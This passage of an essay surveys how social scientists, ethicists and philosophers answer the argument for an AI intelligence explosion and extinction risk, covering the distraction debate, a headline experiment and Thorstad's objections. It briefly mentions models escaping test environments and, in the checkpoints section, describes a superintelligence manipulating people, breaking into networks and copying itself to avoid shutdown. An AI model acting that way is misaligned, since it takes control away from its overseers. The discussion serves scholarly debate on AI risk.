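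The scarcity argument is also much weaker against the first few scholars on a topic than against the thousandth. By 2009, Nordmann and Rip could point to a journal devoted to the ethics of nanotechnology, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports, so they had reason to say that the field had too much speculation. STS scholars had produced nothing comparable on the intelligence explosion. Chalmers wanted a hundred or more people to work on it, which would have left nearly everyone free for other problems.

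### When a future stops being incredible

Nordmann accepted that some extrapolations are reasonable, and his paper offers two ways to recognise them. The first comes from his contrast with global warming, where the people who gave warnings assumed no new human capabilities or scientific breakthroughs. Politicians and the public first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible, then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody, he remarked, was calling for an ethics of life under water. The second is whether a vision is used to justify research that somebody is currently funding, in which case critics can question it as part of the present without having to decide whether it will come true.

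In 2009, self-improving AI did badly on the climate test. Progress was disappointing, as the AAAI panel's chairs had admitted, and an explosion would have required breakthroughs that nobody had made. By late 2026 this had changed. The AI-driven speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic is a present trend of the kind Nordmann wanted people to examine. AI that does AI research also passes his funding test, since the companies are paying for it.

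Passing the funding test is weak evidence of feasibility, because investors fund promises and a sufficiently persuasive promoter could get any vision funded. Nordmann used the test to pick out visions that deserve questioning, and it is sensible for that purpose. In this case, it gives critics of speculation a reason to examine the subject.

The climate test gives a more mixed result. The evidence that AI speeds up AI research does not establish Chalmers's proportionality thesis, and predicting human extinction requires further premises. A scholar applying Nordmann's standards today could reasonably treat automated AI research as a current issue but still regard human extinction as a conclusion that depends on several "ifs."

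The passage about Bostrom has aged badly. Nordmann was right that failing to rule something out is a poor reason to expect it. But Bostrom had asked readers only to consider that human-level AI might exist by 2050, and Nordmann described this as an invitation to consider the consequences of "something that remains incredible". Twenty years later, with 24 years left until 2050, legislatures are debating bills about AI that improves itself. A scholar who followed Nordmann's advice in 2007 would have had little warning of this.

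Nordmann later went further and argued that responsible innovation does not need anticipation at all. STS scholars never uniformly rejected work on the future, and Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, collects the replies to Nordmann. Marianne Boenink pointed out that a good scenario exercise shows how many ways things could go, without predicting which will happen. Simone van der Burg thought that imagining futures helps people reflect instead of deciding blindly. Cynthia Selin regretted that Nordmann had so little background in futures studies, whose researchers had long distinguished these uses. Urueña agrees with Nordmann about the dangers of treating a future as knowledge, but thinks he defined anticipation too narrowly.

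Scholars of responsible innovation have their own strong reason to look ahead. They often cite the Collingridge dilemma, formulated in 1980, which holds that people can still change a technology while it is young but do not yet know what it will do, and that by the time they know, it has become entrenched. The usual response is to involve the public early and keep adjusting as evidence comes in. The halving timetable would leave too little time for such adjustment. If there is any serious chance of such a timetable, the dilemma is a reason to act before the evidence is complete. STS scholars can resist this conclusion by arguing that the timetable is unrealistic, but that would require them to make an argument about growth.

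### Technological determinism

STS scholars also object that forecasts like Good's leave society out. In *Testing AI*, Marres and Sormani (2023) return to what they call a classic critique by sociologists and anthropologists, that AI developers work with a rationalist and individualist idea of intelligence and overlook the social situations in which people act. This critique closely fits Good's picture of machine design.

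A forecaster who makes this omission easily becomes a technological determinist. Nordmann found an example in *The Guardian*, which reported in 2006 that there was no stop button in the race to re-engineer human beings. The article presented future technology as a force of nature, although it depends on people to invest in it, spread it and find uses for it, and they can decline to do so.

In a 2000 essay, Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, feared that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology could copy themselves beyond anyone's control, and suggested giving up some kinds of research. In an early objection of this kind, John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied that Joy had focused on the technology and ignored society. They argued that technologies and societies change each other as they develop, and pointed to genetically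 modified food, which had seemed unstoppable until shoppers and campaigners turned against it. They also recalled Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outrun the food supply, and H. G. Wells, who expected machines to crush society. Brown and Duguid thought both warnings had helped to prevent the futures they described.

Part of this reply is unfair to people who issue warnings. Joy wanted researchers to stop, and nobody who believes that technology follows only its own logic would ask for that. The same goes for Sanders, Casar and Burnham. Determinism is at least as common among people who want to go faster. They reason that there is no point in holding back if a rival will build the technology anyway, and Trump took the race for granted in his remarks to the United Nations.

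The objection is right that Chalmers's argument leaves something out. It includes people only among the defeaters, as something that could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. STS scholars would expect people to be involved throughout. Someone has to order the chips, connect the data centre to the grid, decide which results count as progress, and answer to customers and courts. Whether AI research could run with little human direction therefore depends partly on how laboratories work. STS scholars are well placed to find out which of these jobs AI companies have already automated.

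A process can depend on human choices at the start and still be very hard to stop later. Brown and Duguid's examples all concern societies that had time to react. Farmers had generations to prove Malthus wrong after he published in 1798, and campaigners against genetically modified food had years to act. Chalmers's looser timetable would leave time for a similar response, but a four-year explosion would leave very little. Brown and Duguid's reply is less reassuring the faster growth is, so the question of whether step 4 is true still has to be answered.

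### Forecasts that act on the present

Sociologists of expectations study how predictions affect the people who hear them. Moore's law, for example, began as an observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. Nordmann notes that the computer industry then used it as a roadmap, which helped make it come true. Urueña describes the general worry that promises and hype can set research agendas, direct money and make alternatives harder to see. On this view, a professor's paper on superintelligence adds to the standing of the claims it assesses, whatever its conclusion, so a well-informed scholar has a principled reason to keep quiet. Nordmann and Rip had seen this with nanotechnology, whose most visionary promoters were the first to call for ethical discussion of it.

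Predictions about AI have had such effects. The STS scholar Vassilis Galanos has studied how, between 2014 and 2018, prestigious commentators from outside AI research, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, became authorities on AI as an existential threat. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that, after the release of ChatGPT, talk of a threat to humanity led the British government to change its approach to governing AI.

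Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1980s, extends the worry to critics in *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI* (2023). She asks how people came to treat AI as a single thing, even when they disagree about it, and argues that critics who attack "AI" without questioning that idea risk reinforcing it. She does not deny that the techniques are spreading, but asks for closer attention to where each one is used, by whom and with what effects.

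Her advice would improve the argument about self-improvement. "AI is improving AI" could mean that a model writes code for engineers to check, that it chooses which experiments to run, or that it trains its successor with nobody watching. The word "improving" covers all three, though they have very different implications for growth. The drawback of studying each use separately is that an explosion, if there were one, would result from all of them together, so their combined effect would still have to be worked out.

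These objections do not bear on whether a forecast is true. Cheung's finding would stand whether the threat was real or imaginary, and if it was real, the government was right to change course. The sociology of expectations does give a reason to check who gains from a prediction. That check is relevant to the Statement on AI Risk, which the heads of three AI companies signed. STS scholars should also apply it to reassuring predictions, such as the AAAI panel's, which came from people whose field depended on public goodwill.

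### A review of 81 papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) share these concerns and assessed the academic literature on existential risk from AI against them. They work at the University of Fribourg and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and draw on technology assessment, responsible innovation and STS. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of academic publications, and found 233 records, including 45 duplicates. They read the abstracts of the remaining 188, kept 110, and then dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria. At least two of the three researchers read each of the final 81.

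Bareis and colleagues asked how the papers define AI, how they handle time and probability, and which material and social conditions they discuss. Many papers define AI by comparing it with people, and a considerable share refer to consciousness or sentience. Estimates of dates and probabilities are very common. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make a guess look objective and its author look like an "expert". This is sometimes true, though a stated probability is also easier to dispute than a vague warning.

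The review's most striking judgement is that almost none of the papers do justice to the chips, electricity, investment, institutions or politics on which any future AI would depend. They portray AI as an agent that grows more capable by itself, which the review describes as technological determinism. It names a few exceptions. Thorstad discusses the limits of chip manufacture, Leggett compares AI beyond human control to a corporate economy that already steers people in pursuit of profit, and Singler examines the stories people tell about an AI apocalypse. The review concludes that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", or problems that it would be nice to have, than to possibilities that policymakers must prioritise.

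The omission matters more in some papers than in others. A philosopher asking whether a very intelligent system could have trivial goals doesn't need to mention electricity. The criticism is serious when applied to the claim that each generation of AI will quickly build a better one, because every generation needs manufactured hardware to run on. Bareis and colleagues weaken the criticism by asking for too much. They find it telling that no paper starts from inflation, right-wing populism or the rise of the African continent, but it is hard to see what most papers would gain by doing so.

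They also tend to assume that attention to social conditions would make catastrophe look less plausible, but it can make catastrophe look more plausible, as in Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment.

The review has other limits:

- It gives no counts for its main findings. "Almost no contribution" and "a considerable proportion" are as exact as it gets, and "does justice" is a matter of judgement.
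- The search phrases included "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", but not "intelligence explosion", "singularity" or "superintelligence". A paper about growth alone could easily have escaped.
- The search ended in September 2024 and covered only work in English, so it missed the arguments about self-improving AI that followed.
- Preprints and institute reports were outside its scope, and much of this debate takes place in them.

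The last of these is probably the most important. Bareis and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the literature on AI and existential risk. One such work, Carlsmith's report, includes economic conditions among its premises. Their own review is good evidence that indexed journals contained little work on chips or money by 2024, but weaker evidence that people who worry about existential risk have not thought about these subjects.

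The paper suggests that critics probably also publish elsewhere, since the 81 papers come mostly from computer scientists, engineers and some analytic philosophers. If so, critics and these writers rarely published in the same journals.

### What experts on AI and society put on the list

Shaping AI, a research project in Britain, France, Germany and Canada, asked people who work on AI and society an open question about what mattered in their field. The British part began with an online consultation in autumn 2021. According to Marres (2025), in *Mapping English-Language AI Research Controversies on Twitter, 2022*, the team asked experts from across disciplines for the most important concerns and disputes about AI of the previous ten years. The experts could name anything, and the period included the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the disputes that followed.

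Shaping AI's *Shifting AI controversies* (2023) reports that respondents raised facial recognition most often. Other prominent subjects included corporate research culture, data and machine bias. Respondents also raised opaque systems, the exploitation of workers and the use of personal data without consent. Many of these complaints concern how companies build AI as well as what customers do with it. Large language models were already among the subjects raised a year before ChatGPT was released.

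The project's written account of the answers mentions neither existential risk nor the intelligence explosion. Some respondents may still have mentioned them, since a summary can leave out a subject that only a few people raised, but neither was among the main concerns.

The closest was a dispute over whether machine learning could lead to artificial general intelligence. It was one of five disputes the team chose for closer study. The others were over a risk score in American courts, a hospital data deal, software that claimed to detect sexual orientation, and large language models. (The project's data record lists a sixth, over facial recognition.) On Twitter, the people arguing about machine learning came mainly from the technology industry and from research. Their topics included artificial general intelligence, how machines learn compared with humans, and whether deep learning was "hitting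 a wall".

In March 2023 the team brought about 35 experts from universities, government, industry, activism and the arts to a workshop in London, where small groups judged the state of each dispute and used cardboard strips and plasticine to give it a shape. The group assigned the machine learning dispute explained its verdict by discussing companies' use of personal and public data, regulators who always lag behind, and the public's limited understanding. The explanation Shaping AI published does not mention whether machine learning would produce general intelligence, the question that had started the dispute. The group had replaced it with questions it found more pressing. It also rated the dispute mostly easy to solve, a rating that none of the other four disputes received.

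This workshop took place twelve days before the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause. Its report, published in April, complained that a narrow range of industry voices, such as Musk's, now dominated the debate, and that experts had identified many of the problems with generative AI years earlier. The second point is correct. The first is about who gets heard, and it leaves open whether the dominant voices were wrong about the danger.

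Poletti, Marres and colleagues (2026) published the results from all four countries in *A tale of two controversies*, using answers collected between 2021 and 2023. Controversies about a particular system in a particular place, such as a recommendation algorithm or image recognition in a workplace, were strongly linked to specific topics, while those about generative AI, such as ChatGPT, were weakly linked to a great many topics. The researchers regret this shift from "deep" to "wide" controversies because a deep one usually involves an organised group with a demonstrable stake, who can hold someone to account.

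Existential risk does not feature in either pattern as they summarise it, although a controversy that touches on many topics may well have included it. Their preference for deep controversies helps to explain why it would rank low. Extinction would affect everyone and has not happened, so there is no particular community to consult and no incident to investigate. An approach designed to find local, demonstrable trouble will seldom identify such a danger. Gobbo, Marres and colleagues later took a similar view in *The Shape-Shifter* (2026), writing that the media often exaggerate AI's capabilities, both in delivering benefits and in causing "existential harms", and that this hype distracts from less spectacular damage.

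The consultations are only indirect evidence about STS, because the respondents were experts on AI and society from many backgrounds. Most of what they said also predates the events of 2026. Nobody asked them how likely an intelligence explosion is, so a respondent who put the chance at 20 percent and one who had never heard of the idea could both have answered "facial recognition". The answers can still show the respondents' priorities, since in 2021 they were free to name anything and most did not name superintelligence.

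To separate the possible reasons, someone would have to ask STS scholars directly whether they know the argument, which step they reject, and whether they avoid the subject on purpose. STS scholars at University College London have surveyed AI researchers about their views, and others have studied the AI safety community, but both groups were studying what other people believe.

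## AI ethicists: present harms and the charge of distraction

AI ethicists have been more open than STS scholars about why they set aside extinction risk. Many argue that focusing on extinction from AI diverts attention and resources from the harms AI does now. This distraction argument combines a moral claim, that present harms deserve priority, with a factual claim, that talk of extinction leads people to neglect those harms. Someone can accept the moral claim and still doubt the factual one.

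Experts were already making this argument in 2022, in interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. One, from the arts and humanities, said that the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark made the subject easy to talk about, but did not mean that the greatest risk lay there.

### The people AI already harms

The best-known statement of the moral claim was a reply to the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause. The letter had cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, usually called "Stochastic Parrots". Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter had the wrong priorities. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real. But they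 thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, and that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale, synthetic media were reproducing "systems of oppression", and a few people were gaining too much power.

They also named people who suffer, including immigrants facing "digital border walls", workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the outputs of generative systems, artists whose work companies take for profit, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills. They wanted these people to have a say in what companies build. The letter had objected to "unelected tech leaders" making such decisions. The four agreed, but they did not want academics "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley" to make them either. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*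 quotes one of the four, Margaret Mitchell, who said that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have". Another, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, has more recently stressed the environmental damage from data centres. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, reports that she does not think the data centres are really necessary.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, offers a formula that helps to explain the preference for present harms:

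R = H × E × V

Here R is the risk, H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of whatever is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable that thing is. For a face-matching system at a border, an investigator could estimate H, E and V by counting the errors and the travellers and recording what happened to the people it misidentified. For extinction, E is enormous because it includes every human life until the sun burns out. But Benthall complains that "AI" is far too imprecise a name for the hazard.

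This is a good reason for most ethicists to work on present harms, where they know what to measure and whom to hold responsible. It doesn't show that the risk of extinction is small, because a product with two unknown factors is itself unknown. The complaint about precision is also somewhat weaker than it was, because by September 2026 people who warned of extinction could point to specific hazards, such as models that had escaped their test environments.

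Gebru and colleagues also objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts the blame from companies to machines. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", they wrote. They were right about some of the language of 2023, but a warning about a dangerous product need not excuse its maker, and the Sanders and Casar bill would punish people rather than machines.

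### Whom talk of extinction helps

*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that extinction warnings can double as advertising, a view shared by the critics who suspected a sales pitch in September. Gebru made a more political version of this charge in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She said that technology leaders market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She thinks they want to police themselves and avoid liability under existing laws. She called the result regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

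In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, the philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026) suggests another form of regulatory capture, in which frightened governments will impose rules that rich companies can afford to follow but new competitors cannot. Companies want expensive rules in his account, whereas they want weak ones in Gebru's. Both accounts predict that companies will welcome talk of extinction until somebody proposes a rule that would stop them, so the bills each company lobbies for and against would be a better test than its public warnings.

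Exaggerating AI's dangers to advertise it would also be risky. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* points out that the tobacco and energy industries usually minimised the dangers of their products, and that exaggerating them would probably bring more regulation. Consistent with this, members of Congress proposed bans in autumn 2026. But the bans remain proposals, and a warning that leads to no law could still be good advertising.

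Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling extinction a story that the AI industry itself imposed. The industry has amplified the story, but Good published his paper fifty years before OpenAI existed, and Benthall, also a critic of the story, says that such fears helped motivate many of the companies' founders. O'Sullivan (2025) makes a more careful objection in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, arguing that technology leaders claim power by presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Someone who thinks the danger is real has even more reason to resist that claim.

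Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the extinction scenario and says that constant attention to it has made matters worse. He still defends Coxon against personal attacks and values his testimony about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. This is a sensible way to treat an insider's warning, since an insider may be sincere and know what colleagues believe but be wrong about the future.

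### The critique of the movement's origins

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also question where the goal of building AGI comes from. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an early, optimistic form of transhumanism, modern cosmism looks forward to expansion into space, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the distant future. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the term while Torres was editing a series of articles on eugenics.

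DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a short statement from the research institute that Gebru founded, traces the AGI project to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. A longer summary by Jaiswal (2025), also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, sets out the argument. The first eugenicists, following Francis Galton, tried to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and from the 1990s a second wave hoped to improve people within a single generation through genetic engineering. The seven movements in the bundle descend from transhumanism, share many members, and promise either utopia or doom. Gebru and Torres also find discriminatory attitudes in them, including a preoccupation with IQ, and argue that billionaires who hold such views fund the race to AGI. They accept that not everyone who works on AGI shares these beliefs.

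This history can affect how much a non-expert should trust the people who warn of an intelligence explosion, but it cannot show that one is impossible, because a bad person or movement can produce a valid argument. If a hundred experts reached the same fear separately, that would be strong evidence, but it would be weaker if most of them learned it from one another at the same institutes.

Origins also matter when people define catastrophe. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, notes that Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk included failure to reach technological maturity. A sustainable and fair future without major technological progress would then belong in the same category as nuclear holocaust. Only people who share Bostrom's ideal of human progress have to accept this. The objection doesn't extend to human extinction, which is terrible on almost any view.

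Grba's argument about machines is less convincing. He sees no reason why software built to optimise a goal would make domination its "ultimate purpose". But in the instrumental convergence thesis, control is a means to other goals, and Thorstad's objection addresses that claim.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. One problem is that it covers both people who want to build AGI quickly and people who think it will kill everyone. DAIR's page cites Torres's view that effective altruists and accelerationists have nearly identical visions of the future. They may, but membership in one of the seven movements doesn't indicate whether someone would vote to ban superintelligence.

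Gebru and Torres's most useful argument, which does not depend on this history, is that nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do any task. They therefore recommend "well-defined, well-scoped systems", which engineers can test. Many people who fear extinction also want companies to stop building general systems, but they worry about what such systems might become able to do, while Gebru stresses how unreliable the systems are.

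### Whether public concern shifts

The factual half of the distraction argument contains three claims, and each needs different evidence:

1. People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms. An experiment can test this by showing different messages to randomly chosen groups.
2. Research money moves from present harms to extinction. A test would need grants sorted by topic and funder over many years, along with an estimate of what the funders would otherwise have supported.
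3. Legislators write laws about extinction instead of present harms. A test would need bills, hearings and enforcement budgets from before and after extinction became a prominent subject, and evidence from drafts or officials that one kind of law replaced the other.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives reduce concern about those harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people from an online panel, balanced for ideology and gender. Study 1 included 3,000 Americans, Study 2 included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 included 4,800 Americans.

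Participants read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, immediate harms or benefits, depending on their group, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

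The effects of the extinction headlines were as follows. The adjusted *p* value is roughly the probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large, corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
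| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm also rose, though most of those rises could easily be chance. The seventh, in Study 2, fell by 0.42, as the distraction argument predicts. That fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction, and Study 3, a partial replication, did not find it again. The two impact estimates average to a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter even if it were real. In Study 3, participants also rated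 immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, written from the existential-risk side, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". This goes too far. The participants read five headlines once, whereas critics complain about years of coverage. They also rated each danger separately, so they could score every danger highly. (Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings, which come closer to forcing a choice, but their article relies on the separate ratings.) A newspaper that prints a story about extinction could also have used the space for one about biased software. The natural test of that loss is to compare readers of the two stories, but the effects above compare extinction headlines with no headlines.

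Hoes said more carefully in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. She was probably not biased towards that finding, since she called extinction "sci-fi doom" in her own post about the paper.

Campaigners have found something similar. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), from the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, tested messages about AI and report that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. If they are right, people who want the public to act on extinction risk have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

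### Money and law

The reconstruction of the distraction argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* covers where research money goes and what legislators do, neither of which experiments on headlines can show. Its first premise attributes four effects to talk of extinction. The paper examines whether each effect occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

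1. *Hype and investment increase.* Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. The paper finds no evidence that talk of extinction caused this and considers ChatGPT a simpler explanation. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.
2. *Executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves.* Executives are prominent, and self-regulation could distract from present harms, but the paper traces their prominence to the money and power they already had.
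3. *Companies steer discussion towards future risks.* The paper finds little evidence of this. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.
4. *Politicians concentrate on future AI.* In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses.

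The second premise is that these effects would amount to distraction. The paper argues that attention is not always zero-sum but acknowledges some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. It judges the distraction argument "largely unsupported".

That verdict fairly describes the evidence in early 2025, but the counter-evidence is also thin. A few decisions by one governor cannot show what California would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter. The institute has an obvious interest in the paper's conclusion, though this doesn't invalidate the analysis.

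The paper's evidence on funding comes mainly from a 2023 essay by Erich Grunewald, who found that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding as interest in extinction risk grew. The paper calls some of Grunewald's evidence "suggestive". Even with continued funding, these organisations may have grown more slowly than they would have without that interest. Gebru and Torres estimate that billionaires have given tens of billions of dollars to the TESCREAL movements, but that total covers seven movements and doesn't show that the donors would otherwise have funded research on gig workers.

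A donor who cares mostly about the distant future probably would not have funded work on present harms anyway. Work on existential risk is more likely to displace work on present harms where the total is fixed, such as in a research council's annual budget or a department with one post for an AI ethicist. Those would be good places to look for displacement, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Nordmann's argument about scarce moral attention lacks the same evidence.

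There is a little more evidence on law. Cheung's finding that talk of a threat to humanity changed the British government's approach after ChatGPT supports the claim that such talk affects policy, but it does not establish that ministers dropped a measure on present harms as a result. Surveys that ask officials the same questions in successive years could help. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* uses two such surveys, from 2022 and 2023, though officials' opinions are only indirect evidence about legislation.

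Legislators could also cause distraction by writing a law whose duties apply only once AI reaches some future ability, which would let companies continue today's harms until then. The paper mentions this possibility but found no sign in 2024 that politicians were choosing it. The Sanders and Casar bill has the opposite problem, if Reason is right that it would also ban existing models.

### Human frailty and checkpoints

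The same paper reconstructs two other popular arguments against concentrating on existential risk. One is the argument from human frailty, which holds that reducing ordinary human failings would be protection enough. The paper accepts that reducing them is worthwhile anyway and would lower many serious risks. It doubts that AI threatens humanity only through frailty, because researchers working separately could each act sensibly and still create a danger together. Calling that frailty too would make every accident count as frailty and leave the premise empty. The paper also rejects the conclusion that there is little need to study superintelligence or takeover, partly because someone may have to study those scenarios to learn which human failings matter most.

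The checkpoints argument grants that superintelligence may be possible and hostile. Its premises are that any such threat must first pass several checkpoints, and that people can intervene at each one. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the shortest version when he wrote of a doomsday computer: "don't build one". Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply energy and chips, and so would want to preserve them until machines could run the whole economy. Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people would not simply notice and turn the computers off. (Schmidt has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.)

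The paper accepts that important checkpoints exist but denies that people could intervene effectively at all of them. Once a superintelligence exists, it could earn money, manipulate people, break into military networks and copy itself elsewhere. Intervening before anyone builds one is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger and agree to stop, which the laboratories did not do in 2023.

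The reply about later checkpoints is too simple because it considers only a superintelligence, which by definition excels at planning and persuasion and so would outwit people. A system only somewhat more capable than people, like Chalmers's AI+, might still depend on a power station whose staff could switch it off. How long such checkpoints would remain useful depends on how fast systems pass from that stage to superintelligence. If this takes decades, Richards and colleagues have a strong point. On the halving timetable it would take months, and the checkpoints would offer little protection.

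### Who took part, and who worries about both

Critics mostly made these arguments in newspapers, blogs and interviews. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply that takes existential risk seriously, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* found hardly any academic publications that developed the opposing case systematically, apart from Müller and Cannon's.

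Academics had been writing about the ethics of AGI for years before that editorial. A discourse analysis of this literature, based on database searches that began in May 2019, covered 81 articles and books: 38 from an engineering database, 39 from a philosophy database and four from both. Technical and philosophical writers agreed that the ethics of AGI is fundamentally about reducing existential risk, but the technical writers wanted experts to govern AGI, while the philosophical writers favoured democratic control.

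Social scientists hardly feature in the analysis, partly because the search covered engineering and philosophy databases. The analysis is therefore better evidence that philosophers and engineers were discussing extinction well before ChatGPT than that everybody else was silent. It does suggest that many ethicists who objected in 2023 were objecting to a literature that people in other fields had written.

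*Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, classifies definitions of AGI and finds that they contain incompatible values and assumptions, which is a good reason to ask what exactly a forecaster is predicting. Thorstad has analysed the argument from power-seeking in detail, and he also wrote in 2024 that attention to existential risk threatens to distract from near-term harms. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, in Current Affairs, argues that AI risks many kinds of catastrophe whether or not it causes extinction, and questions why private companies should have such power. In 2023, Gebru and colleagues made a similar point about the concentration of power but, unlike the article, dismissed the larger danger.

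The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom Hoes and Gilardi cite, argues that the two kinds of risk need not exclude each other. Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by superintelligence, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken societies until they cannot recover from a shock. On the accumulative view, ethicists who work on disinformation or concentrated power may already be reducing existential risk. Their work would do much less against an intelligence explosion lasting four years, so they would still need to know how likely one is.

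## Policy researchers and philosophers who dispute the growth claim

Only a few philosophers and policy researchers have closely examined the growth claim, that each generation of AI would quickly build a better one. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes the most detailed case against it. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeded ours.

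### Thorstad's five reasons

1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. In Bostrom's model, the first doubling of intelligence takes seven and a half months, a thousandfold gain takes just under 18, and the curve shoots up towards infinity at the 18-month mark.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, and in the 2000s it produced less than one, after adjusting for inflation.
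3. One bottleneck can slow a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program without limit but can't speed up the rest, the program runs at most ten times faster.
4. Resources and physical laws set limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

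Thorstad also stresses that an intelligence explosion would require growth to stay fast for a long time. A 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but as that year ends, the population is a little over eight billion.

The demand for extraordinary evidence puts the burden of proof on believers, so Thorstad asks whether Chalmers met it. Chalmers had defended his proportionality thesis by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He thought a fairly small difference in ability explained why Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confused intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent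 and never designed a computer. Both replies are convincing, and they leave the thesis without support, though they don't refute it.

Thorstad's fifth reason is weaker than it looks. His main evidence is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, for example in the Elo ratings that rank chess players. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Elo ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. So when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Nobody knows which scale is right for measuring the ability to design AI, which is a problem both for Thorstad and for anyone who says that AI's intelligence is growing exponentially.

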